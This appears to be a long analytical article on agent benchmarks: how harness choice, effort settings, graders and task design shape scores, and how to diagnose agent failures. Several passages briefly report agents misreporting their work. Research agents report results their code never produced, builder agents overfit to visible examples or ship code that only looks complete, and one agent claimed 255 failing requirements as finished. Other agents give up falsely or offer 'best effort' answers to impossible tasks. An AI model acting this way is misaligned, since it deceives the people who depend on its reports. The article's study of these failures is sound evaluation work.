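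GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.1 Sol ranks first, depending on the harness. Fable scores 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code but 4.7 points lower in Codex. Opus and GPT-5.2 show a similar reversal in AlphaEval's finance tasks. But OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol score about the same in Claude Code as in Codex, so a buyer can't assume that every OpenAI model does badly in Claude Code.

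The OpenClaw Foundation led the study, and several of the paper's authors help maintain the OpenClaw harness. OpenClaw tied with Pi for the highest average in November and came third in December, 0.04 points behind Hermes. These differences are too small to show that any harness is best, so the conflict of interest has little effect on the main result. It would matter more if someone used the averages to promote OpenClaw. A separate concern is that GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the three leading models, grades 90 of the tasks.

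It isn't clear what the harnesses do differently. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but 518 failed only because the answer didn't name all the required source files. A harness with built-in instructions to keep answers short could fail many tasks like this even if the agent chose restaurants just as well. Koc and colleagues changed the prompt, tools and software together, as anyone comparing finished harnesses has to, so their results can't separate the effects of each.

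They also ran every model at three effort levels, which control how much reasoning a model does. The median model gained about 10 points between its lowest and highest level, slightly more than the 8.3 points between its best and worst harness. A comparison of harnesses that lets the effort level vary could easily measure the effect of effort instead.

### Why some studies find a large harness effect

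In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often affects performance on long tasks more than the model does, provided the models are about equally capable. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The harness averages were 53%, 58% and 63%, while the model averages were all between 57% and 59%. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

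This ratio depends heavily on what they compared. They picked three models that a public leaderboard placed close together, but built the harnesses to be different. The weakest harness has no retries or checks, while the strongest checks every step and can return to an earlier saved state. This is a fair test of whether harness design can matter more than the choice between similar models, and it clearly can. But the ratio doesn't show how much a typical buyer gains by switching products.

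The paper also reports that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals involve a lead of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts. The evidence that better harnesses raise all three models' scores is much stronger than the evidence that they change the ranking.

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how the effect varies between kinds of work. They ran up to four models in the same four harnesses (DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi and Codex) on six benchmarks, with four attempts per task and the same permissions and resource limits for every pairing. The table below divides the differences in the three studies and AlphaEval as in the two-by-two example. In a larger grid, the variance of the models' averages is the model's share, the variance of the harnesses' averages is the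 harness's share, and the rest is fit. Fit includes luck here, because these averages can't separate the two.

| Comparison | Model | Harness | Fit and luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEval: 2 models, 2 harnesses | 72% | under 1% | 28% |
| The same four configurations, finance tasks only | 9% | under 1% | 91% |
| ShellBench: 18 models, 5 harnesses | 94% | under 1% | 5% |
| ShellBench: the 5 best models only | 19% | 40% | 41% |
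| SWE-bench Verified: 3 similar models, 3 purpose-built harnesses | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| VitaBench: 4 models, 4 harnesses | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| SWE-bench-45: 4 models, 4 harnesses | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench: 4 models, 4 harnesses | 9% | 67% | 23% |

The harness share depends on which models are compared, so no single row applies to every case. The two ShellBench rows come from the same experiment, but the harness share rises from almost nothing to 40% when the weaker models are dropped. In any study that includes both very strong and very weak models, the model will matter most. Buyers usually choose among a few strong models, so the second ShellBench row is closer to their situation.

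The last three rows use the same models and harnesses, so the difference between them comes from the tasks. VitaBench consists of service conversations in which the agent calls a company's software. Almost all runs finished properly in every harness, and the harness averages differ by only 3 points. LOCA-Bench requires long planning while keeping track of a lot of material. On that benchmark, Codex beat every other harness by at least 15 points with all four models, and the model MiniMax M3 scored 87% in Codex compared with 13% to 24% in the other harnesses.

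This suggests that the harness matters a lot when a task needs something that only some harnesses do well, such as managing a long history. The basic harness's results on Harvest fit this explanation, since that harness has weak search tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a public result that also fits. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in a harness designed for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one.

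#### When a pairing simply doesn't work

Sometimes a model and a harness are so badly matched that the score is not a useful measure of either. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that lasts several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70 in OpenCode and 59 in DeepAgents, but only 12 in Pi and Codex. Nothing looked broken in Pi and Codex, where over 99% of the runs ended normally and produced output a grader could read.

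*When Agents Fail* includes a search for the cause of the 58-point gap. In 40.5% of the attempts in Pi and 6.75% of those in Codex, the model's reasoning at some point included a plan to act immediately, but the response contained no action. The researchers found no such cases in the runs that they could check in the other two harnesses. But the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others in the same harness, so most of the gap remains unexplained. A team that sees a gap of this size should look for a technical fault before it draws conclusions about the model or the harness.

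Some harnesses seem better in general. Zhang and colleagues express the score of each model-harness pairing as a percentage of that model's best score in any harness, counting only runs that ended properly. OpenCode averaged 87% across three models and six benchmarks, ahead of Pi (77%), Codex (74%) and DeepAgents (64%). It stayed first whichever model or benchmark they removed, while the order of the others changed. A team that chose a harness by testing any two of the models would have picked OpenCode, which scored at most 2.7 points below the best harness for the third. This suggests that one harness could serve a company using several models, although three models are too few to support a general rule with much confidence.

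#### When the harness does the model's work

At the other extreme, all models tie. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang and colleagues examine their own data-collection benchmark, in which the harness handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

The grader contributed to the tie because it checked the form of the output but not whether the data were right. When the researchers let the model make the decisions and also graded the data, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Neither change alone was enough. The researchers conclude that a benchmark can measure a model's ability to make a decision only if the harness leaves that decision to the model. If it doesn't, the benchmark's builders should either change the harness or describe the score as the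 whole system's.

A tie like this isn't a problem for a buyer. If a cheap model in a good harness does the job as well as an expensive one, the buyer can take the cheap one.

### What a buyer should test

A company that plans to use Claude Code or Cursor should test that product, with the model and settings its staff will use. Lu and colleagues leave the models' settings at each product's defaults for this reason. If the company blocks web access or certain tools, the test should block them too. The company doesn't need to know how much the model and the harness each contribute to the results, because it will buy both.

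A model's public score can help buyers make a shortlist but shouldn't decide the purchase. In AlphaEval, a buyer who chose Opus for its overall score of 64.41 and then ran it in Codex would have lost 11 points.

Companies that build their own agents can combine models and harnesses freely, but they can miss a better combination if they pick the best model first and then look for the best harness for it, as many naturally would. In AlphaEval's finance scores, a team already using Codex would find that GPT-5.2 scores highest of the four models in that harness, at 62.8. It would then try GPT-5.2 in other harnesses and choose GitHub Copilot, where it scores 63.4. The team would miss Opus in Claude Code, which scores 70.4, because Opus came last in Codex.

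Testing every combination avoids this, but AlphaEval's six models and four harnesses would need 24 full runs. Evaluators can reduce the work by trying every combination on perhaps 20 tasks, dropping the clearly bad ones, and running the full benchmark on the best four or five. Twenty tasks are too few to identify the best combination but enough to spot a clearly bad one like Kimi in Pi.

The comparison should also include cost. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 62.5% and cost roughly $1.10 each time it tried a task, while GPT-6.1 Sol reached 61.4% for about $0.19. For most everyday work, the cheaper model is the obvious choice, and changing the harness could easily affect the pass rate by more than the 1.1 points between them.

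### What a claim about a model needs

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new model is better at agent work in general. A single harness can't establish this, even with thousands of tasks. Hardy and colleagues measure the problem by asking how closely two randomly chosen harnesses would agree about the models if both used the same tasks. With the same symbols as in the reliability formula in the previous section, the agreement is

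(V_model + V_task/n_tasks) / (V_model + V_task/n_tasks + V_harness + V_rest/n_tasks)

A value of 1 means that both harnesses agree on which models are better. Differences that depend on the tasks count towards agreement, because both harnesses run the same tasks. Again, adding tasks can't reduce V_harness. With 100 tasks and the invented variances from the previous section, the agreement is only about 0.5.

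On nine real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate values from 0.15 for the web-browsing test Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Both estimates are rough, and the true value for Online-Mind2Web could plausibly be anywhere from near 0 to 0.58. But ranking models in one harness is clearly much safer on some benchmarks than on others.

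They also found that changing the harness often changes which tasks an agent solves but not how many. This is another reason to be careful when interpreting equal averages, because two products with the same score may be good at different work.

There are two common ways to compare models:

- Run all of them in one standard harness. This is cheap and makes it easy to repeat the test, but the result is a ranking for that harness. A standard harness isn't neutral, since it may happen to suit one model better.
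- Run all of them in several harnesses, and report every pairing. This shows whether a model's lead holds up when the harness changes, but each extra harness requires a full set of runs.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends testing at least two models in at least two harnesses that differ in some important way. That is enough to reveal a problem like the one with Opus and GPT-5.2, but not to show that a model is better in general, because both harnesses might happen to suit it. Testing in three or four harnesses from different makers, including at least one from a company that makes none of the models, would be much more convincing. If the model leads in all of them, the developer can claim that it is better in general. If it leads only in the developer's own harness, the developer should claim only that the combination of model and harness is better.

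ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in interactive environments, is a recent example of how much the setup around a model can affect its score. ARC Prize, which runs the test, confirmed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

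Both of Astra's scores are useful. The 100% shows developers building on Astra that the model can solve the whole test if the software around it suits it. The 70.3% is the score to compare with Fable's 79%, and it puts Fable ahead. A table that used Astra's 100% instead would reverse the order, but only Astra would have been tested with software adapted to it. Testing Fable in a setup adapted for Claude would also be fair, and might change the result again.

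### What a report must disclose

Readers can judge any of this only if the report describes the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a "Harness Card" with headings for execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. The table below combines its main items with others that caused problems in the studies above.

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
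|---|---|
| Exact model, provider and effort setting | GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of ShellBench attempts at its lowest effort and 66.4% at its highest |
| Harness name and version | AlphaEval's Codex column combines two versions |
| Instructions, tools and context files | Context files helped only one of Harvest's two harnesses |
| How the harness shortens or stores earlier work | Long tasks such as LOCA-Bench's may depend on it |
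| Limits on steps, time and tokens, and the rules for retrying | An agent may fail only because it ran out of time |
| Checks before submission, permissions and human approvals | A harness that catches mistakes raises the score of every model |
| Changes made for particular models | In ShellBench's OpenClaw runs, two GPT-6.2 models needed an adjustment to one type of request |
| Pairings tested, runs per pairing and reasons for gaps | Cursor's average looks high because it ran only Opus |
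| Who makes the harness and who paid for the test | ShellBench's lead organisation makes one of the harnesses |

Koc and colleagues left out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Hermes because they couldn't control which provider would run the model. A company that uses an open-weight model through a service that chooses the provider has the same problem, since the provider might change without anyone noticing.

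Makers of commercial products rarely publish all their instructions or their rules for shortening a conversation, so outside testers can't fill in the whole table. They can still report the version, date and settings, and keep a log of every tool call and output, as Lu and colleagues did, so that others can check what the agent did even if they can't see why. The version and date matter because products change often. Claude Code was at version 2.1.70 in AlphaEval and 2.1.292 in ShellBench, and an old score may not describe the product a company can buy today.

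## Finding out why agents fail

AlphaEval's average score of 30 in human resources doesn't show what needs fixing. The model may have misjudged the candidates, the harness may have lost part of a résumé, the sandbox may have crashed, or the grader may have rejected a reasonable shortlist. To find out, someone has to read the record of the run, which contains the agent's tool calls, their results and the files it produced.

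### From a low score to a cause

The grader and the environment are the first things to check, because one bug there can cause many failures. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness no agent could reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic also advises that a task is probably broken if a leading model fails it in every one of many attempts.

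*Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a benchmark involving customer-support agents, uses a fixed order of checks for each failed criterion. It first rules out technical faults such as sandbox timeouts. It then checks whether the agent's builder left out a rule the agent needed. It looks last for an error by the agent, such as never asking the customer about a decisive detail. This order makes the labels consistent but hides overlapping causes. If the rule was missing and the agent also forgot to ask, the label records only the builder's omission.

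The next step is to find where the run first went wrong. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause as the first departure from a correct run and assigns it to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader. This point can be far from the visible failure. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), computer science students examined 1,140 failed runs from five benchmarks. The decisive mistake came a median of 48 steps before the end. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. At least two people should therefore examine a run when the diagnosis matters.

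Language models can help find the cause of a failure in a long record, but they tend to settle on the first plausible explanation. Raj and colleagues tested this on 50 failed runs with a median record of 286,000 tokens. Telling Claude Opus 4.8 to keep looking for evidence it hadn't read raised its F1 score from 0.47 to 0.61, while telling it to reconsider its answer barely helped. For GPT-5.5, the two instructions worked equally well. On short records, extra rounds often made the model abandon a correct answer, so a team should use them only on long ones.

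The reader also needs the files, because a final report can hide what happened. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied 800 runs of research agents and warn that an agent may report results its own code never produced. A judge that could open the code, logs and data found 81% of the problems that experts had identified. A judge with only the transcript found 64%. (The first judge also had a more structured rubric, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.)

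#### Not found, or found and misused

Lu and colleagues recorded AlphaEval's runs partly so that, when a report contained a wrong fact, they could check whether the agent had ever seen the right one.

One AlphaEval task asked for a report on AI startups, including failures. No model mentioned the distressed sale of Robin AI, a prominent case, because none searched specifically for failures or bankruptcies. In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right research paper but credited it to the wrong institutions. It also reported the paper's accuracy on one benchmark, 43.3%, as the average, which was 62.1%.

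Better search instructions might fix the first problem but not the second, which requires checking each figure against its source. If the record is unclear, the team can give the agent the missing document and rerun the task. If the agent still gets the fact wrong, it has a problem using information, whatever happened in the search.

Misuse becomes more common as the amount of data grows. Lu and colleagues found that agents copying figures from several documents into one table put about 5% in the wrong row or column when there were fewer than 20 data points, and about 25% when there were more than 100.

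### Rerunning the failure in another product

Running the same case in a second harness helps show whether the model or the harness caused a failure. Two cases from AlphaEval illustrate this, and also show how easily a single rerun can mislead.

In the first case, the task concerned the latest funding round of Harvey AI, a company whose users are lawyers. In that round, the company raised $160 million at a valuation of $8 billion. Claude Opus 4.6 described an older round of about $300 million at a valuation of about $3 billion, and didn't warn that the figures might be outdated. It did the same in both Claude Code and Cursor, so Lu and colleagues attribute the error to the model.

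They are probably right, but both products ran in the same kind of sandbox, and their searches may have failed for the same reason. Running another model in Claude Code would help settle this. If that model found the $160 million round, Opus could have found it too. If it didn't, the team should also look at the search tools, although presenting old figures as current would still be Opus's error.

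In the second case, GPT-5.2 scored 0.4 out of 1 on a research task in Codex and 0.0 in Claude Code. The model ran between 5 and 75 searches per task, and it sometimes cited "tool limitations" and submitted a template with placeholders. Lu and colleagues think Codex's instructions encourage the model to search more. This fits its average scores over all 11 technology research tasks, which were 60.3 in Codex and 48.4 in Claude Code.

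However, this single task is weak evidence. Lu and colleagues report no repeated runs for GPT-5.2, and a model this erratic might score 0.4 on one run and 0.0 on the next in the same product. Five runs in each product would show whether the gap is stable. Instructing Claude Code to keep searching would then test the explanation for the gap.

| What to change in the rerun | What to suspect if the failure disappears |
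|---|---|
| Nothing | Chance |
| The harness | The original harness, or its fit with the model |
| The model | The original model, or its fit with the harness |
| The input, by adding the missing fact | The search |

A failure that survives all four reruns often comes from the task, the environment or the grader.

Fei and colleagues skip this step. They find the same failure patterns in all eight combinations of model and harness they tested and conclude that the models are responsible. But they ran each model in only one harness, and six of the eight combinations used Claude Code. Their results show that the problems are widespread, but don't rule out that a better harness would fix them.

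Reruns can also use variants of the original task. *ProbeAgent* (2026) starts from 14 tasks, automatically builds variants that might provoke failures, and groups the failures by the error they share. This can help a team find out whether one striking failure is part of a pattern.

### AlphaEval's six failure types

Lu and colleagues examined about 130 AlphaEval results and describe six types of failure.

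| Failure type | Case |
|---|---|
| Errors that cascade | The agent puts a startup in the wrong industry, which spoils later sections of its report |
| Poor subjective judgement | The agent can check for five years of Python experience but can't infer leadership potential from the teams a candidate has led |
| Failed retrieval | No model finds all three papers that the rubric requires in a research survey |
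| Contradictions between sections | A report says the startup can win more customers' spending than its reachable market contains |
| Misread constraints | The agent reads a tolerance of ±10 volts as ±5 volts |
| Unusable format | The agent picks the right six candidates but describes them in a paragraph instead of the required list |

The last case is an illustration based on the hiring task, because Lu and colleagues describe format failures only in general terms.

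Some of these failures may not be the agent's fault. On hiring tasks with measurable criteria, agents scored two to three times as high as on tasks that needed an overall judgement. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' poor judgement, but the recruiters may have used information that wasn't in the résumés. They also report that a strong candidate early in the batch inflates the agent's ratings of later ones. This is easier to test, because a team could shuffle the résumés and see whether the shortlist changes.

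The research survey's grade is also debatable. Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor wrote a long survey that showed real understanding of the field but discussed related papers instead of the three in the rubric. If nothing in the request pointed to those three, the rubric was too narrow.

The procurement failures are more clearly the agents' fault. Agents that optimised each attribute separately, such as price or power consumption, spent 26% more on average than necessary, because they missed savings such as a slightly more expensive part that needs less cooling. When the requirements contradicted each other, agents offered a "best effort" solution in most responses instead of saying that no solution existed. This is dangerous because a buyer might order parts that can't meet all the requirements.

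A benchmark therefore needs both impossible and solvable tasks to test whether an agent can tell them apart. Agents can give up too easily. The UK government's AI Security Institute reviewed its own test records and found several agents that often gave up on difficult tasks. About 30% of these agents' messages said in effect that the agent had not been given enough information to solve the task.

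#### Do curated benchmarks miss these failures?

Lu and colleagues say the six types are specific to production and don't show up in coding benchmarks. In their discussion, they say the gaps don't show up in research benchmarks in general. They are partly right about coding benchmarks but wrong about research benchmarks in general.

Cascading errors occur in both production and curated benchmarks. In one failed run in *LongRCA Bench*, taken from the curated benchmark TravelPlanner, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. The mistake went uncorrected through the rest of the planning and several checks, even though the agent fixed a separate budget error. The collection also includes 128 failed runs from SWE-Bench Pro. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses 565 runs on SWE-bench and 1,851 on TerminalBench to study how early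 errors compound. Someone has to read the record of a run to find where an error began, because neither a failed SWE-bench task nor a low AlphaEval score shows this.

Lu and colleagues consider format failures the type most specific to production, but they are common in curated tests too. For example, CORE-Bench's grader rejected the answer "96.12". Anthropic also describes Terminal-Bench tasks where the tests required a script at a particular file path that was not in the request.

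The claim is strongest for subjective judgement and contradictory prose. A coding benchmark graded only by software tests has no candidates to rank and no investment report to check for consistency. But a curated benchmark can include such work. Fei and colleagues' tasks, for example, are built from published papers and require long written reports. Because these failures depend on the kind of work, a company can discover them without production tasks, but it needs its own tasks to learn how often they happen in its work.

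AlphaEval can't provide general frequencies either. Lu and colleagues give shares only within failed retrieval:

- about 35% missed the specific sources required
- about 30% presented outdated or invented facts
- about 15% gave up searching too early
- about 10% attached the wrong details to a source
- about 10% overlooked bad news

The analysis is qualitative, and Lu and colleagues don't report how many people sorted the failures or how often those people agreed. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may fail in different ways. The six types are useful as a checklist for reading records, but they are a poor basis for predicting what a current agent will get wrong.

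*Agents' Last Exam* offers a rough comparison from other professional work. Sun and colleagues attribute 30% of its classifiable failures to a wrong strategy, 25% to gaps in domain knowledge, 17% to giving up early and 10% to output format. Such percentages depend on the categories used. One run can also have several problems, so *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) allows its seven categories to overlap.

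### DeliverBench: errors that travel through a project

Most benchmarks start each task with clean input files, so an agent's earlier mistakes don't affect its later work. DeliverBench, published in November 2026, lets those mistakes carry over. Liu and colleagues worked with 13 experts to reconstruct 11 professional projects from real materials. The projects, which include an audit, a refinancing and a set of legal agreements, contain 150 subtasks and require 111 final files.

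The agent keeps the same workspace throughout a project, and later subtasks build on the files it produced earlier. Nobody replaces a faulty file with a correct one. Of the 661 input files, 423 (64%) arrive after the project has started, as new evidence or client feedback that may require changes to finished work.

In the refinancing project, for example, the agent works through 13 subtasks. It assesses the borrower's finances, permits and equipment, then uses its findings to propose loan terms. It enters the terms into a financial model and uses the model to write its messages to lenders. Simulated lenders ask questions about the documents the agent actually sent, so two agents can receive different questions. If the agent forgets an unresolved permit condition early on, the final signing documents may omit it.

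Liu and colleagues grade each subtask when the agent submits it and grade the final package at the end. All seven systems scored lower on the package:

| System | Subtasks | Final package | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 79.8 | 65.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 76.7 | 63.7 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Claude Code | 73.9 | 58.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in Qwen Code | 73.2 | 60.4 | 12.8 |
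| Kimi K3 in Kimi CLI | 70.7 | 59.4 | 11.3 |
| GLM 5.2 in Claude Code | 63.0 | 44.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gemini CLI | 58.1 | 40.4 | 17.7 |

#### What went wrong between the files

In several cases the agent had the right information and even wrote it down, but didn't apply it everywhere it was needed. In the clearest example, from the financial due diligence project, GLM 5.2 recorded a payment correction in the workbook's change note but didn't update the schedule behind the calculations. The agent needed to find every calculation that depended on the number, and better search for information wouldn't have helped.

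Other agents made similar mistakes with decisions and conclusions. In the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its summary that nobody had verified whether the data were complete, but still called the sample complete in its detailed workpaper. In an interior design project, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that the client wanted to remove a dressing table, but left the earlier decision to keep it on the list of active decisions. Someone following that list would wrongly keep the table.

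In the audit, all seven systems met the four criteria that directly addressed a set of review comments. But only four systems passed the check that the changes had reached the other affected files, and only one passed the check that a reader could trace the changes across those files.

Agents can also repair their own work. In a fraud investigation, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on the second subtask because it never submitted a required workbook of reconciled transactions. During the third subtask, it found that the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows, from data it had kept. Its final package scored 84.2, the highest of the seven. If every subtask had started with fresh input files, the results would have included the zero but not the recovery.

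#### How much of the gap comes from the criteria

Liu and colleagues take the gap as evidence that completing subtasks isn't enough to deliver a project. But the subtasks are graded on 3,828 criteria, while the final evaluation reuses 1,150 of these and adds 485 new ones about consistency between files and the package as a whole. If the final criteria are harder to meet, they could produce a gap even if the agent's work never got worse.

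The new criteria don't seem to be the main reason. No system averaged more than 65.7 on the reused criteria, whereas the best averages on the new ones were 73.0 for consistency and 74.3 for the package. If anything, the new criteria probably raised the final scores. Severe penalties also explain little. Only two of the 77 final scores are zero, one for Kimi and one for GLM, and the gaps are still 8.0 and 15.3 points without those two projects.

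The selection of reused criteria is a more serious problem, because they may be harder than the 2,678 that Liu and colleagues didn't reuse. The final files can also come mostly from late subtasks. In the refinancing project, all six come from the ninth subtask or later, so the comparison is between an average score for the whole project and a score for files from its last part. If late subtasks are harder, the final score will be lower even if the agent preserves its work perfectly.

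The gap also varies widely between projects. Averaged over the seven systems, the final package scored 26 points lower than the subtasks in financial due diligence but about 3 points higher in a futures research project. Due diligence may have more figures to keep up to date, or its reused criteria may be unusually hard. Each system attempted each project only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

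The cases are therefore better evidence that agents lose track of changes than the average gap is. To measure how much this hurts the agents' results, Liu and colleagues could apply the same criteria to the same file at its first submission and again at the end. They saved both versions but don't publish the comparison. If the file met a criterion the first time but not the second, the agent would have either damaged good work or ignored new information, and the record of its actions would show which.

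## Comparing the results with curated benchmarks and with real use

Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 64 on AlphaEval. If the same agent scored 90 on a curated benchmark such as SWE-bench, the 26-point difference wouldn't measure how much harder production work is, because AlphaEval gives partial credit for long reports, SWE-bench counts only tasks that an agent fully resolves, and the tasks have little in common. Lu and colleagues also didn't run their 14 configurations on matching curated tasks, so AlphaEval alone can't show that production tasks give different results.

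A good comparison changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. These are the common designs, from strongest to weakest:

| Design | What stays the same | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the same output in two ways | Task, agent and output | The graders |
| Run the same task under two conditions | Task, agent and grader | The changed condition, or variation between runs |
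| Put two benchmarks side by side | At most the agent | Tasks, graders, pass rules, harnesses or dates |

Grading the same output twice is the best way to find out whether a benchmark's grader accepts the right work. It can't show how an agent handles a vague request, because the output already exists. To test that, a builder has to run the same task with and without the missing information, as AM-Bench and LHAW do. The JetBrains pilot also used this design, sending the same request as one message and as three.

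### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

In a March 2026 study, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, graded the same patches in two ways to find out whether the projects' maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 of the patches on GitHub. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and these three Python projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainer reviewing each patch either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

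Maintainers differ in taste, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR also submitted 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the adjusted rate. The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. The unadjusted acceptance rate was 34.9 points lower, at about 21%, and dividing that by 0.68 to allow for maintainers' strictness towards human work gives about 31%. By this estimate, maintainers would merge only a little over half of the patches that pass the tests.

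The size of the gap depends on the 68%, which comes from a small sample, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in that figure. The sample is also compatible with a true rate of 55%, which would make the gap about 18 points, or 81%, which would make it about 30. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would exaggerate the gap, but METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favours the agents.

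Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code and for not fixing the problem. Failures to fix the problem are the most serious for the benchmark, because its tests exist to catch them. Better models didn't always raise the acceptance rate. Claude Opus 4's rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality.

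METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after reading the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without their usual automatic checks, and all the patches came from one harness. Newer models may do much better. The study is strong evidence that passing the tests was not enough for a merge in 2025, but the 24-point gap it found is not a reliable correction for current scores.

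A company can add a human baseline to its own expert checks by mixing a few pieces of staff work into the outputs that its experts grade blind. The share of staff work that the experts accept shows how strict they are.

### Most tests passed, few jobs finished

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests coding agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Each of the 101 assignments is in a different open-source project. The agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words and has eight hours to find the remaining requirements in documents, chats and conversations with colleagues, write the code, test it and report what it has done. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (roughly, "Coding agents fail at asking their team questions"; Cornelißen, 2026).

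| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The 63% and 8% scores come from the same tests, so the gap between them is not a difference between benchmark and real-world results. They differ because only the 63% includes credit for unfinished work. Like the 8% score, a SWE-bench score requires every test to pass, so those two are comparable.

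Some of the drop from 63% to 8% occurs because an assignment is complete only if every requirement is met. Claude reported 826 requirements as finished, or about eight per assignment. An agent that had a 63% chance of meeting each of eight requirements, independently of the others, would complete 0.63⁸, or 2.5%, of its assignments. Stripe's test of payment integrations has a similar gap. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents averaged 78.1% on that test, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

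#### How much was due to missing information?

SWE-CoWork also compares how agents do on the same tasks when they have to collect the requirements from colleagues and when they receive them all at the start. Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests when they received all the requirements at the start, but neither completed more assignments. Having to collect requirements therefore makes the agents pass fewer tests, but it isn't the main reason they fail to finish assignments.

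The size of the jobs more likely explains why agents complete so few of them. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average, while the human patches in SWE-bench change 33 lines. Agents might complete equally few jobs in a curated benchmark if the jobs were as large, even with perfectly clear instructions. SWE-CoWork is good evidence that agents struggle to finish large assignments, but weaker evidence that realistic office conditions make them fail.

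Claude fell short at several stages of the work. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed even though Claude knew the requirement. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests.

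GPT-5.6 Terra plays all the colleagues, and Cornelißen points out that nobody has compared its answers with those of real colleagues. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which also simulates an organisation, looks at how other benchmarks check their simulated people. Two of the checks it considers would be useful here: repeating the test with another model playing the colleagues, and having real people play them.

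#### Visible and hidden cases

Agents can also do well on examples they have seen and badly on the rest of the job. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has 25 tasks in which a coding agent builds another agent for a customer. The builder can test its work on a few example cases. The graders then freeze the finished agent and test it on cases the builder never saw.

Systems that scored above 90 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026). Twenty of the 50 attempts scored zero. Some builders had fitted their agents to the examples, and others had written code that looked complete but didn't work.

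The acceptance test is also harder than the examples, because its unseen cases cover the full requirements and an agent can fail outright on a single condition. So fitting to the examples explains only part of the gap. Whatever the cause of the gap, a demonstration on those examples would have badly misled a customer.

### When the tests are wrong

Faulty tests can also make a benchmark reject good work. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 362 tasks outside the audit may also have faults.

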